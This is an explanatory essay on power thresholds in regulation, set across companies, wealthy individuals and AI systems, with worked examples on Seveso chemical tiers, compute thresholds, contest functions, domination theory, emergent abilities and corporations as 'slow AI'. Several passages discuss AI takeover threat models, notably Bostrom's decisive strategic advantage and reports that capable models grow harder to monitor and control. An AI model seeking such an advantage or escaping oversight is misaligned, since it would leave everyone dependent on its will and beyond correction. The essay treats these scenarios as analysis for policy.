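# Power as a threshold for regulation: should capability above some level be limited in companies, people and AI systems?

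## What do power and a regulatory threshold mean?

A regulatory threshold is a level of some measured quantity at which legal treatment changes. The quantity may be a bank's assets, a factory's stock of chlorine or the number of people who visit a website each month. Legislators use thresholds to put heavier duties only on those who could do great harm. A harder question is whether the law should limit power itself above some level, whoever or whatever holds it.

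By December 2026, the heads of some AI companies were asking for limits that would bind their own companies. On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable the most advanced AI becomes relative to people. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law to slow the most advanced AI work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and VandeHei and Allen (2026) collected similar calls from Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI chief in *AI leaders beg*. The question of whether to limit capability also applies to companies, because a firm can grow until its customers, its suppliers and even a government cannot do without it. It applies to very rich individuals too, because they can buy newspapers and whole firms and finance election campaigns.

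### Power, capability and concentration

Power here means the ability to bring about effects, including effects that other people resist. Power *to do* something is the ability to achieve a result, such as curing a disease or building a bridge. Power *over* someone is the ability to change what that person can do or has to put up with, whether or not they agree, as when a judge sends a defendant to prison. A doctor needs only the first kind of power to cure a willing patient.

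Capability is what a system, firm or person is able to do, whether or not they ever do it. Power to do something also depends on circumstances, although in ordinary speech people often use the two terms interchangeably. Testers can measure a capability in a laboratory, but to have an effect outside it, the holder also needs access, money, permission, or at least the absence of a barrier.

Concentration describes how power is spread among holders. It is high when one or a few of them have a large share of the power in some domain. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* warns against power in the hands of "a few companies, governments, or individuals".

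| | Power to do something | Power over someone | Capability | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | A drug maker supplies a whole country with vaccine | The only employer in a town cuts wages, and the workers have nowhere else to go | The drug maker's plant could fill ten times as many vials as it does | One company owns every hospital in a region |
| Person | A donor pays for a new university | A landlord evicts a tenant | A billionaire could buy a newspaper but never has | One person owns most of a region's newspapers |
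| AI system | A model finds and repairs a flaw in a bank's software | A screening program turns down a job applicant, who cannot appeal | A model can find such flaws in a test, though no bank has given it access | A single model screens most of the job applications in a country |

A company, person or AI system can have great capability and little power, or the reverse. A highly capable model that its developer keeps on a sealed computer, with no customers and no internet connection, has almost no power over anyone outside the company. A crude program that sorts job applications by keyword can determine whether a stranger gets an interview, even though a student could write it in an afternoon. Whether that power belongs to the program or to the employer who runs it is open to argument. Among people, a brilliant surgeon may have no power over anybody except through the patients' consent, while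 a landlord needs no special skill to have a good deal of power over a tenant.

Concentration differs from the others because it depends on an actor's share. The owner of the only shop on a small island has all of a tiny market, while a giant bank among twenty equally large ones has enormous resources but a modest share. If every firm in an industry doubles its output, each has twice the capability but the same share as before. A firm can therefore break a limit on size while staying well within a limit on share, or the reverse.

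The same point holds for imagined futures. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives its author's personal views rather than the company's, describes a hypothetical business that can do almost everything without human labour, including research, contracts, investment and manufacturing. According to the essay, if that capability spread across the economy, it could give a small number of people extraordinary power and wealth, or it could leave everyone equally powerless. The machines would be equally capable in both cases, but who held power, if anyone, would differ.

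### Triggers, caps and proxies

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. Someone measures a quantity and compares it with a fixed value, and those above the value face more scrutiny than those below. The report's example from banking is the Dodd-Frank Act, under which the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in total assets. This kind of threshold is a trigger, meaning that extra duties apply above it but the activity stays lawful.

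A cap is a threshold above which the law forbids the activity, or the size itself. American law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any part of a children's product that a child can reach, and a toy that exceeds this limit is illegal whatever paperwork its maker files. Bommasani and colleagues' definition fits only triggers, although the lead limit is one of their examples.

Permits fall between triggers and caps. Under the American Clean Air Act, a chemical plant needs a permit if it emits, or has the potential to emit, 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. Formally this is a trigger, since crossing the threshold adds a duty to get permission, but the more often the authority refuses, the closer it comes to a cap. OpenAI's November proposals contain elements of both. A ceiling on capability relative to people would be a cap, even if it moved over time, while a demand for proven safeguards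 before each further step is closer to a trigger.

Legislators fear the damage that a bank's collapse would do to everybody else, but nobody can read that damage off a balance sheet. So they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity such as the bank's total assets, to stand in for what the rule is meant to address.

Bommasani and colleagues list some practical tests for a good regulatory threshold. People have to agree on how to measure the quantity it uses, and the measurement has to be available in time. An AI developer can estimate the cost of training a model before training starts, but learns how the model performs only once it exists and how it affects the public only after release. A rule about how to train a model therefore cannot depend on those later measurements. Outsiders also have to be able to check the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York as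 a warning that when companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, most may conclude that it does not.

Even a good proxy covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. If a legislature tried to regulate the makers of risky AI models by number of employees, the rule would catch a supermarket chain that is only trying out AI. It could also miss some of its intended targets. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic could look small by head count, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation can build a hugely influential model. Most risks also rise gradually, while a threshold changes the rules abruptly. A threshold of $250 billion in assets would separate a bank with $249 billion from one with $251 billion, although the first is hardly safer.

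### A worked example: the EU's Seveso rules

On 10 July 1976, an accident at a plant in Seveso, Italy, released a cloud of dioxin, a long-lasting pollutant, and exposed thousands of people. The European rules that followed are still named after the town. They cover around 11,000 industrial sites, according to The Brussels Times' *Seveso disaster’s legacy persists as EU vows tougher safety rules*, published in July 2026 for the fiftieth anniversary. The current version is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012).

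An annex to the directive lists dangerous substances, most with two quantities. For chlorine, the European Union set these at 10 and 25 tonnes. The following scheme applies to a site where chlorine is the only dangerous substance.

| Chlorine on site | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 tonnes | Outside the directive | None under these rules |
| 10 tonnes or more, but under 25 | Lower tier | Take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents; tell the authority what is on site and how much; write and apply an accident prevention policy |
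| 25 tonnes or more | Upper tier | All of the above, plus a safety report that sets out possible accidents, an internal emergency plan, and information for the authority's own plan for the surrounding area |

Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years, unless the authority has set a different schedule based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. People living near an upper-tier site, as well as nearby schools and hospitals, must receive safety instructions without having to ask for them. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counted 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, about 43 per cent of them in the upper tier. The duties that come with passing a threshold are not always met. In 2022, 21 per cent of the emergency plans for areas around upper-tier sites had gone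 more than three years without a test, mostly because of the pandemic.

These thresholds are triggers, because the annex sets no amount above which chlorine becomes illegal. A company may keep a thousand tonnes if it meets the upper-tier requirements. The directive's ban depends on conduct, and national authorities must stop the use of any site, in either tier, where the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient.

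The thresholds vary enormously between substances. Phosgene, a poison gas, puts a site in the lower tier at 0.3 tonnes and in the upper tier at 0.75, while the thresholds for petrol and other petroleum products are 2,500 and 25,000 tonnes. The legislators used weight as a proxy for the capacity to cause a major accident, and a tonne of phosgene has far more of that capacity than a tonne of petrol. A site can also be covered because of its combined stocks. Under the directive's summation rule, the operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the fractions for substances with the same type of hazard. If the total reaches 1, the site is covered. For example, six tonnes of chlorine is 0.6 of the lower-tier threshold, and 2.5 tonnes of hydrogen sulphide, another toxic gas, is 0.5 of its own. The total is 1.1, so a site with both is in the lower tier, although neither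 stock would put it there alone.

An operator's intentions do not affect a site's tier. A waterworks that keeps 30 tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water is an upper-tier site, and so is a careless manufacturer with the same stock. In the directive, the European Union defines a hazard as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation "with a potential for creating damage", and separates it from risk, which is the likelihood of a particular effect. Quantities that an operator expects to hold also count towards the threshold, as do quantities that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control. Good behaviour can affect how often inspectors visit, but it does not move a site to a lower tier.

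Weight is still only a proxy for danger. Nine tonnes of chlorine beside a school may threaten more people than 25 tonnes in open country. To correct for such errors, the directive requires authorities to identify neighbouring sites where one accident could set off another, and lets them waive the emergency plan for the surrounding area if the safety report shows that it is unnecessary. The Commission can also propose removing a substance from the list if it proves incapable of causing a major accident in practice. The directive deliberately excludes military sites and most transport by road, rail and pipeline, whatever the quantity involved.

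### Training compute, frontier developers and superintelligence

The closest equivalent to a ship's tonnage in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a total rather than a rate per second. The best-known legal thresholds are 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Compute resembles weight as a proxy, since a developer can estimate it in advance and the owner of the computers can check it. But it is less stable than weight, because better training methods keep changing what a developer can get out of a given amount of compute, while a tonne of chlorine is as poisonous today as it was in 1976. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that compute thresholds may need very frequent updating.

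Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each law defines the group differently.

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most kinds of thinking. The idea of a legal threshold for it predates the appeals of late 2026. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called for special oversight of AI projects above some level of capability or compute in May 2023. Unlike a tonnage threshold, a threshold for superintelligence is defined relative to human ability, which can change. OpenAI's November proposal would therefore let the limit rise as human capabilities grow.

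## Does power become different in kind when there is enough of it?

Most risks rise gradually, so legislators would have a better reason to set a threshold if power changed in kind at some level instead of only growing.

One argument that it does begins with the ordinary checks on the powerful. Suppose a factory poisons a river. Inspectors can read its records and find out what it released. The neighbours, a court and the police can together make the owner stop, and somebody can clean the river, at least in part. All of these remedies depend on what other people are able to do. The argument concerns what happens when they no longer can:

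1. Checks on an agent work only while others can jointly resist it, understand it or undo what it does.
2. At some level of power, others can no longer do any of these things.
3. Above that level, everyone depends on the agent's will.
4. So power above that level differs in kind from power below it.

An agent here is anything that acts on goals of its own, which certainly includes people and may include companies and AI systems.

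Any one of the three abilities is often not enough to check power, though the opening premise assumes it is. Prisoners may understand a guard and still be unable to stop him, and a government that could close a fraudulent bank won't do so while the fraud stays hidden. Checks can therefore fail long before all three abilities are gone. The premise also leaves out the agent's own restraint. A defender of the argument has to hold that a general's scruples about using an invincible army are no check at all.

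### Actions that nobody can foresee or reverse

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973) that modern technology had changed the nature of human action, and that ethics had to change with it. He began with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human beings for crossing the sea, ploughing the earth and netting fish. In the world of that chorus, the soil recovers from the plough and the sea never runs out of fish. People could do great harm to each other, but not to nature as a whole. Ethics therefore dealt with people who lived at the same time and close together. Nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended results of a well-meant and well-considered act, and people had little need to predict distant effects because their power did not reach far.

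Jonas thought technology had changed all this. Its effects now spread across the planet and into the distant future, and they are very large and irreversible. They also accumulate, so later generations act in conditions that the first actors never faced and for which experience is no guide. People's ability to predict these effects falls behind the technical knowledge that gives them their power. Jonas concluded that people have a duty to find out the consequences of their actions and to admit how little they know. In *The Concept of Responsibility* he put the reasoning as a syllogism: technological power has changed the nature and scope of human action, an ethics has to match the kinds of action it governs, and so people must review the ethics they have.

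Jonas's work supports the idea that power can become different in kind when there is enough of it. A village with nets cannot empty the sea, but a fleet of factory trawlers can, even though both are fishing. In his account, however, humanity holds this power collectively, through millions of separate decisions. No single driver or power station changes the climate, so nobody is at the mercy of one agent's will. Jonas shows how people can lose the ability to foresee and undo the effects of their actions, but he leaves open who, if anyone, is in charge when that happens.

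These losses also don't follow the amount of power closely. A hiker with a match can destroy a forest that took a thousand years to grow. Some weak computer programs are hard to interpret, while a large army may be easy to understand. The link may be closer for AI. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and warns that AI vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. In general, though, the three abilities fail at different levels of power for different actors. The premise that all of them fail above some level depends mostly on the ability to resist, since people who can stop an agent can at least limit the damage they failed to foresee.

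### When does joint resistance fail?

Economists study this with contest functions, formulas that turn the resources of each side into its chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied them to battles, election campaigns, strikes and lawsuits. In the standard version, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two sides' resources raised to some power *m*. If one holder has a share *p* of all the resources and everybody else together has the rest, then

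chance that the holder wins = *p<sup>m</sup>* / (*p<sup>m</sup>* + (1 − *p*)*<sup>m</sup>*)

The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. When *m* is 1, a side's chance of winning equals its share. When *m* is higher, a modest lead raises that chance more.

| Holder's share of resources | Chance of winning, *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
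| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.999 |

Moving from 0.4 to 0.6 of the resources is the same gain in every column, but its effect on the chance of winning depends on *m*. With *m* at 1, the chance rises from 0.40 to 0.60. With *m* at 5, it rises from about 0.12 to 0.88, which turns a likely loser into a likely winner. Near a half share, each extra percentage point of resources adds about *m* percentage points to the chance of winning. There would be a true jump only if *m* were infinite, when the larger side would be certain to win. Hirshleifer notes that Frederick Lanchester's equations of combat amount to this extreme case. For any finite *m* the curve is smooth, although that may not matter to someone who faces odds of a thousand to one.

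The model assumes that there are only two sides and one contest, that a unit of resources is equally effective in anyone's hands, and that only the ratio between the sides' resources matters. Nobody has measured *m* for a struggle between, say, a government and an AI system, so the table illustrates a possibility and is not a prediction.

Hirshleifer himself thought the ratio form unrealistic for many conflicts. It implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, and that rational opponents never settle into peace and never simply submit, although real ones sometimes do both. He proposed an alternative in which the *difference* between the two sides' resources determines the outcome:

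chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(theirs − own)</sup>)

where *k* sets how much each unit of difference counts. He expected the ratio form to suit an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed, and the difference form to suit conflicts where the weaker side can hide and the stronger one gets tired or distracted.

The ratio form gives the stronger side the same chance of winning a contest of 60 units against 40 as one of 600 against 400. In the difference form, with *k* at 0.04, its chance rises from 0.69 in the smaller contest to more than 0.999 in the larger one. A regulator who trusts the ratio form would therefore watch a company's share of resources, while one who trusts the difference form would also worry when all companies grow at the same rate. Sung-Ha Hwang, who tested contest functions against battles of the seventeenth century and the Second World War, found no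 consensus about which form is more plausible.

Applied this way, both forms also assume that everyone else acts as a single side, which favours the resisters. Suppose a holder with 0.3 of the resources faces seven rivals with 0.1 each, and *m* is 5. The holder's chance of winning is about 0.01 against all seven together, but above 0.99 against any one of them alone. If the holder could fight them one at a time without losing strength, the chance of beating all seven would be about 0.97. The share of resources at which resistance fails therefore depends on how well the others cooperate, and it can be far below half.

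Rivals who fall behind may also stop trying to catch up. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which players build up power over generations and use it to win conflicts over resources. Competition keeps power evenly shared in small societies, but in large enough ones, one player or a few end up with all of it, because players who fall behind have less and less reason to invest in catching up. This result follows from the model's assumptions, including that the chance of winning a conflict depends on the difference between the players' power (a difference-form contest function). *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) showed that a balance among rivals with no government above them lasts only if fighting is indecisive enough and everybody earns enough to survive.

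### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. He compares humans facing a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. A superintelligence with this kind of lead could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with only one effective decision-maker at the highest level.

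An agent may have such an advantage and not use it. After the Second World War, only the United States had atomic weapons, and it offered a plan for international control of atomic energy. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western allies could easily outvote his bloc, and the Cold War followed. Bostrom argues that many of the things that restrain people in that position would not restrain an artificial system. Most people, for example, would refuse to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI system might accept. Its capability alone does not determine whether it would, since a very capable system could also be very cautious.

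This concept is the clearest example of the premise about failing checks, because an agent that could take over the world could also defeat everyone who jointly resisted it. It is less helpful for setting a threshold. As EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, the advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today. No fixed level of capability confers the advantage, and other people's progress can take it away. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to survive later attacks. A group that released an engineered virus could kill millions of people without being able to govern a town. Legislators who waited for signs of a decisive advantage would miss agents that nobody can stop in time but that will never rule anyone.

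### Dependence on another's will

Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, hold that something has gone wrong when an agent becomes impossible to check, even if it treats everyone well. They define freedom as the absence of domination, meaning unchecked power to interfere in someone's life, whether or not anyone uses it. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) is slavery. Enslaved people whose owner leaves them alone are still unfree, because the owner could change his mind. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this view, called its ideal "anti-power" in 1996 and "non-domination" a year later. His informal test is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

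Pettit's fellow republican Frank Lovett denies that the powerful can reduce domination by regulating themselves, and Pettit asks for external checks that remove their option to interfere. On their view, people still depend on the scrupulous general, even though his scruples change what happens to them. If that is right, everyone under an unstoppable agent is dominated, however kind the agent is.

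Critics reply that this makes domination far too common. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman observed that kind, muscular people could overpower their neighbours at any time. She suggested that only actual or attempted interference should count as domination, whereas republicans consider vulnerability itself an injury. People who agree with Friedman will accept the earlier steps of the argument but reject its conclusion about a benevolent agent.

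Another difficulty concerns resistance. Keith Dowding argued that whatever a person might do, some coalition of other people could always stop them. If a possible coalition is enough for domination, then everybody is always dominated, and the word no longer distinguishes one person's situation from another's. Lovett answers that a coalition counts only if it is a "latent team", a group that has already solved the problem of acting together or is about to. The students in an ordinary classroom could drive out their professor if they all acted at once, but they are not a latent team because none of them has reason to expect the others to join in. The diners and staff of an expensive restaurant are one when a homeless man walks in to use the toilet, because each can count on the rest to help remove him.

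The same standard should apply when the group is doing the checking. Eight billion people could in principle unite against almost any company, ruler or machine, but a merely possible alliance restrains the agent no more than the unorganised students threaten their professor. Humanity is a latent team only if it has treaties, courts, habits of cooperation and some way to notice the danger in time. If those institutions decayed, a company could therefore become too powerful for humanity to check without growing.

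Republican theory also gives reason to doubt that dependence appears only above some high level of power. A single employer can dominate a worker who has no other way to earn a living, and domination comes in degrees. An unstoppable agent differs from a bad employer because there is no remedy for its domination. A legislature can pass a law against unfair dismissal and a court can enforce it, or the worker may later find another job. No one can enforce a law against an agent that everyone together cannot resist, and there is nowhere else to go. Power at that level matters because people cannot restore a check on it once they have lost it. This is a reason to act before any agent reaches that level, while its exact position is still uncertain.

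Dependence also does not end if a second agent becomes equally strong. Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally matched gunslingers, either of whom can kill the other by drawing first. He concludes that they dominate each other. Other philosophers object that domination requires unequal status, and that the gunslingers are merely in danger. Either way, two overwhelming powers that restrain each other may still leave every bystander dependent on both.

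### If power grows smoothly, is every line arbitrary?

A sceptic can accept most of this and still object to thresholds, because power grows in small steps. One more server or customer never makes a controllable company uncontrollable, so it seems that no number of such additions can, and that any line between the two kinds of company is invented.

The reasoning has the form of the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so by repetition a single grain should be a heap too. Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. Kit Fine argued in 1975 that a statement containing a vague word is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the word precise. On both views, some piles are clearly heaps and others clearly are not,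 so a blurred boundary does not erase the difference. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, calls the error the "continuum fallacy" and avoids it by examining which specific abilities a company has and which it lacks. It notes that companies still face rivals of equal size, governments and public opinion.

Lawyers have long faced the same problem. In his 1928 dissent in *Louisville Gas & Electric v. Coleman*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes observed that a line between night and day, or between childhood and maturity, looks arbitrary when considered alone, because it could almost as well lie a little to either side. But there has to be a line, and logic cannot fix it exactly, so he thought courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is far from anything reasonable.

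These replies support drawing a line but don't show where it should go. In the column of the contest table where *m* is 5, a holder with 0.2 of the resources is in a clearly different position from a holder with 0.8, but the formula gives no reason to intervene at 0.6 rather than 0.55. A legislator has to choose on other grounds, such as what can be measured and which mistake would be worse. Mistakes matter more with a cap than with a trigger, because a company that falls just above a trigger by mistake has some needless paperwork, whereas one that falls just above a cap has to give up something that may have been harmless.

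### Do AI abilities appear suddenly?

If capability jumped at some point, legislators could put the line there without being accused of choosing it arbitrarily. For a time AI researchers thought they had found such jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones suddenly did much better. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and they borrowed a general definition of emergence in which "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior".

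Wei and colleagues' examples had different thresholds. A technique for adding eight-digit numbers started to help at about 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP of training compute, while models needed 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, almost 30,000 times as much, to improve on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even on the same set of simple arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 improved sharply at 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and Google's LaMDA only at 10<sup>23</sup>. Wei and colleagues warned that better training data could lower these thresholds, and that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress.

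*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) builds on that warning by explaining how all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to score a point. If its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, its chance of getting all five rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. On a graph, the second series looks like a sudden jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump disappeared, and a larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

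Later work has not fully vindicated either side. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear when a model's overall error in predicting text falls to a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under gradual scoring.

Part of the confusion came from looking at one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random starting values, and found that they fell into two groups, those that had learned to add long numbers and those that had not. The groups stayed distinct under gradual scoring, so the jump between them was real, but the proportion of models that succeeded changed smoothly with size. Below a minimum size, no model could learn to add numbers longer than those in its training examples, but most models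 learned to do so only at a much larger size. The researchers saw the same split when they partly reset a language model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and retrained it 80 times on the same mix of news and exam questions. Some copies learned to give valid multiple-choice answers and others scored almost zero. With a model three times as large, all 80 copies learned.

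Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked five sizes of a model called Pythia during training, with ten random starts for each. An ability such as continuing a repeated sequence appeared abruptly, at a different moment in each run and earlier on average in larger models. It appeared as the model changed which earlier words it used to predict the next one. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new pattern of word use into a version saved shortly before the change, that version showed the ability too. These models had at most 410 million parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026, so it is unclear how well the result applies to those systems.

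AI as a whole has improved fairly steadily. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes six years of predictable gains from more compute and data, regular enough for institutions to plan around. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that specific abilities can still appear unpredictably while overall performance improves, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable they are.

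The argument about scoring matters less for regulation than it first seems, because some real outcomes are all-or-nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that when a score rises gradually and a test records only whether it exceeds a pass mark, the results can change sharply. A classroom test can give partial credit instead, but an attack on a bank's computers either gets in or does not. A model that gets nine steps out of ten right may do no damage until it learns the tenth. Gradual scores can then serve as a warning, because they rise before the attack succeeds. A limit on training compute is less precise. Judging by Zhao and Baherwani's experiments, one model can have an ability that another of the same size lacks completely, so a compute threshold can at best mark a level above which a dangerous ability is likely.

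## Are large corporations comparable to superintelligent AI?

Several writers have argued that large corporations are powerful non-human agents that people already live among. If so, legislators considering limits on AI can learn from a few centuries of experience with companies.

A corporation is an artificial entity that exists only because the law allows people to create it. It pursues a goal, usually profit, that can conflict with human welfare, as when a company sells cigarettes. It can outlive its founders, and it commands more money, labour and expertise than any individual. People who worry about superintelligence roughly have in mind an AI system with these same features and far more intelligence than any person.

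### Corporations as slow AI

Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quoted the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross making this comparison. He complained that the world now serves "non-human entities with non-human goals". In an abstract that Gizmodo reprinted, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers also described corporations as artificial creatures that take part in society as intelligent agents. He thought the risk of robots taking over was very small.

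In his December 2017 talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee. He argued that a company must bring in revenue, whatever it makes, or it will go bust or a bigger company will take it over. He compared this need for revenue to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would use up all the metal in the solar system to make them. Companies usually earn their revenue by selling things, but some change their surroundings instead, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars over buses and trams.

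Stross conceded that carmakers alone are not a pure maximiser, and that the pattern appears only when one adds the oil, road-building and insurance industries. But nobody runs all those industries, so it is doubtful that together they form one agent with a goal. His figures also weaken the claim that corporations outlive people. The typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by the time of his talk, largely because companies buy one another.

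In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, another science-fiction writer, Chiang (2017), began with Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had wondered why such a clever machine would never consider whether its plan was a good idea. Then he noticed that companies fail to do this too. Their managers are capable of it, but the market does not reward them for it. He concluded that technologists had modelled their idea of superintelligence on their own companies, and he worried far more about the market dominance of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Those two worries are harder to separate now that Google is a frontier AI developer.

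The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He agreed that companies and superintelligent AI are alike in that both can know what humans value without having any reason to act on it. Facebook's staff, for example, know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company gains nothing from that. Alexander denied that this likeness makes AI any less dangerous, just as the resemblance between stars and fusion power plants does not mean that nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. Some of his readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. That is mostly true, but Chiang also wrote that the technologists' fears need not "reflect a real threat", and his comparison does not support that claim.

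The political scientist David Runciman, in *The Handover* (2023), treats modern states and corporations as machines, built out of human beings, that transformed human life long before computers did. He argues that they spread widely because the same design works in very different places, whoever the staff are. He takes his model from Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an artificial man. In Runciman's reading, Hobbes's state is no cleverer than the people in it, but it has "superagency", the ability to act on a scale that no individual can match. If the same is true of corporations, they can have enormous power without being superintelligent.

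Runciman also sees a large difference between companies and states. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript* (Lewis and Runciman, 2023), an interview on the technology columnist John Naughton's website, he says that even the most powerful companies lack an army and a currency. When Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg tried to launch a currency called Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. But a company can have an army, as the East India Company did.

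### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

How intelligent a corporation is depends on the kind of intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and according to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, their joint performance must vastly exceed that of any current system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they take.

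| Form | A task that many workers can share | A task that they cannot share | How far a corporation has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Auditing a thousand small firms in a month | Calculating a forecast in which each hour depends on the hour before | It gets more work done, but no single line of thought goes faster |
| Collective | Designing an airliner | Choosing the next move in a game of Go | To a high degree for work that divides, though below Bostrom's standard |
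| Quality | Gathering observations to test general relativity | Inventing general relativity | Hardly beyond its best employee |

A company can hire more people, but it cannot make any of them think faster. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, gives the example of an operating system, which no number of programmers could write in one minute. Organisations are often slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but only as fast as any other person would. If the company has a cleverer response to theft, people worked it out months or years earlier, when they wrote its procedures. Bostrom noted that a digital mind could have components ten million times faster than neurons. It would not necessarily think ten million times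 faster, but a company has no comparable advantage.

Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. According to Arbital, a single engineer at Boeing could not design an airliner nearly as good as the company's. Even small groups have an advantage on some tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects experiments that compare groups with individuals. In 1932, Shaw gave logic and word problems to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often, partly because members caught each other's mistakes. But in 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions. In a 1938 experiment, groups beat individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them up.

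A large corporation's limits are clearest in work that can't be divided among its staff. In 2010, a company the size of Microsoft could have hired the strongest Go player it could find, but its other employees would hardly have made it better at Go than that player alone. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of people from all over the world who chose their moves together online.

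A simple model shows why adding employees does little to improve a company's strategy. Suppose that the quality of strategic ideas varies as IQ scores do, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that a company asks each employee for one idea and picks the best. The best idea would score about 123 on average with 10 employees, 138 with 100, 149 with 1,000 and 173 with a million. Real companies would do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and managers may not recognise the best idea. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a winning move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert commentators. A committee of strong players would probably have rejected it. According to Arbital, companies are usually less clever at business strategy than their smartest employee.

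A company can do little to improve its own intelligence, since most of that intelligence is in human brains that it cannot redesign. It can train people and reorganise departments, but reorganisation often produces more bureaucracy instead. An AI system might be able to rewrite the methods by which it thinks, and its developers can certainly copy it. Ngo expects developers to run many copies of any successful general system, which would give it the strength of a corporation as well as its own (*AGIs as collectives*, 2020).

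### What holds companies back

Four things hold companies back: their staff, the cost of coordinating them, competition and law.

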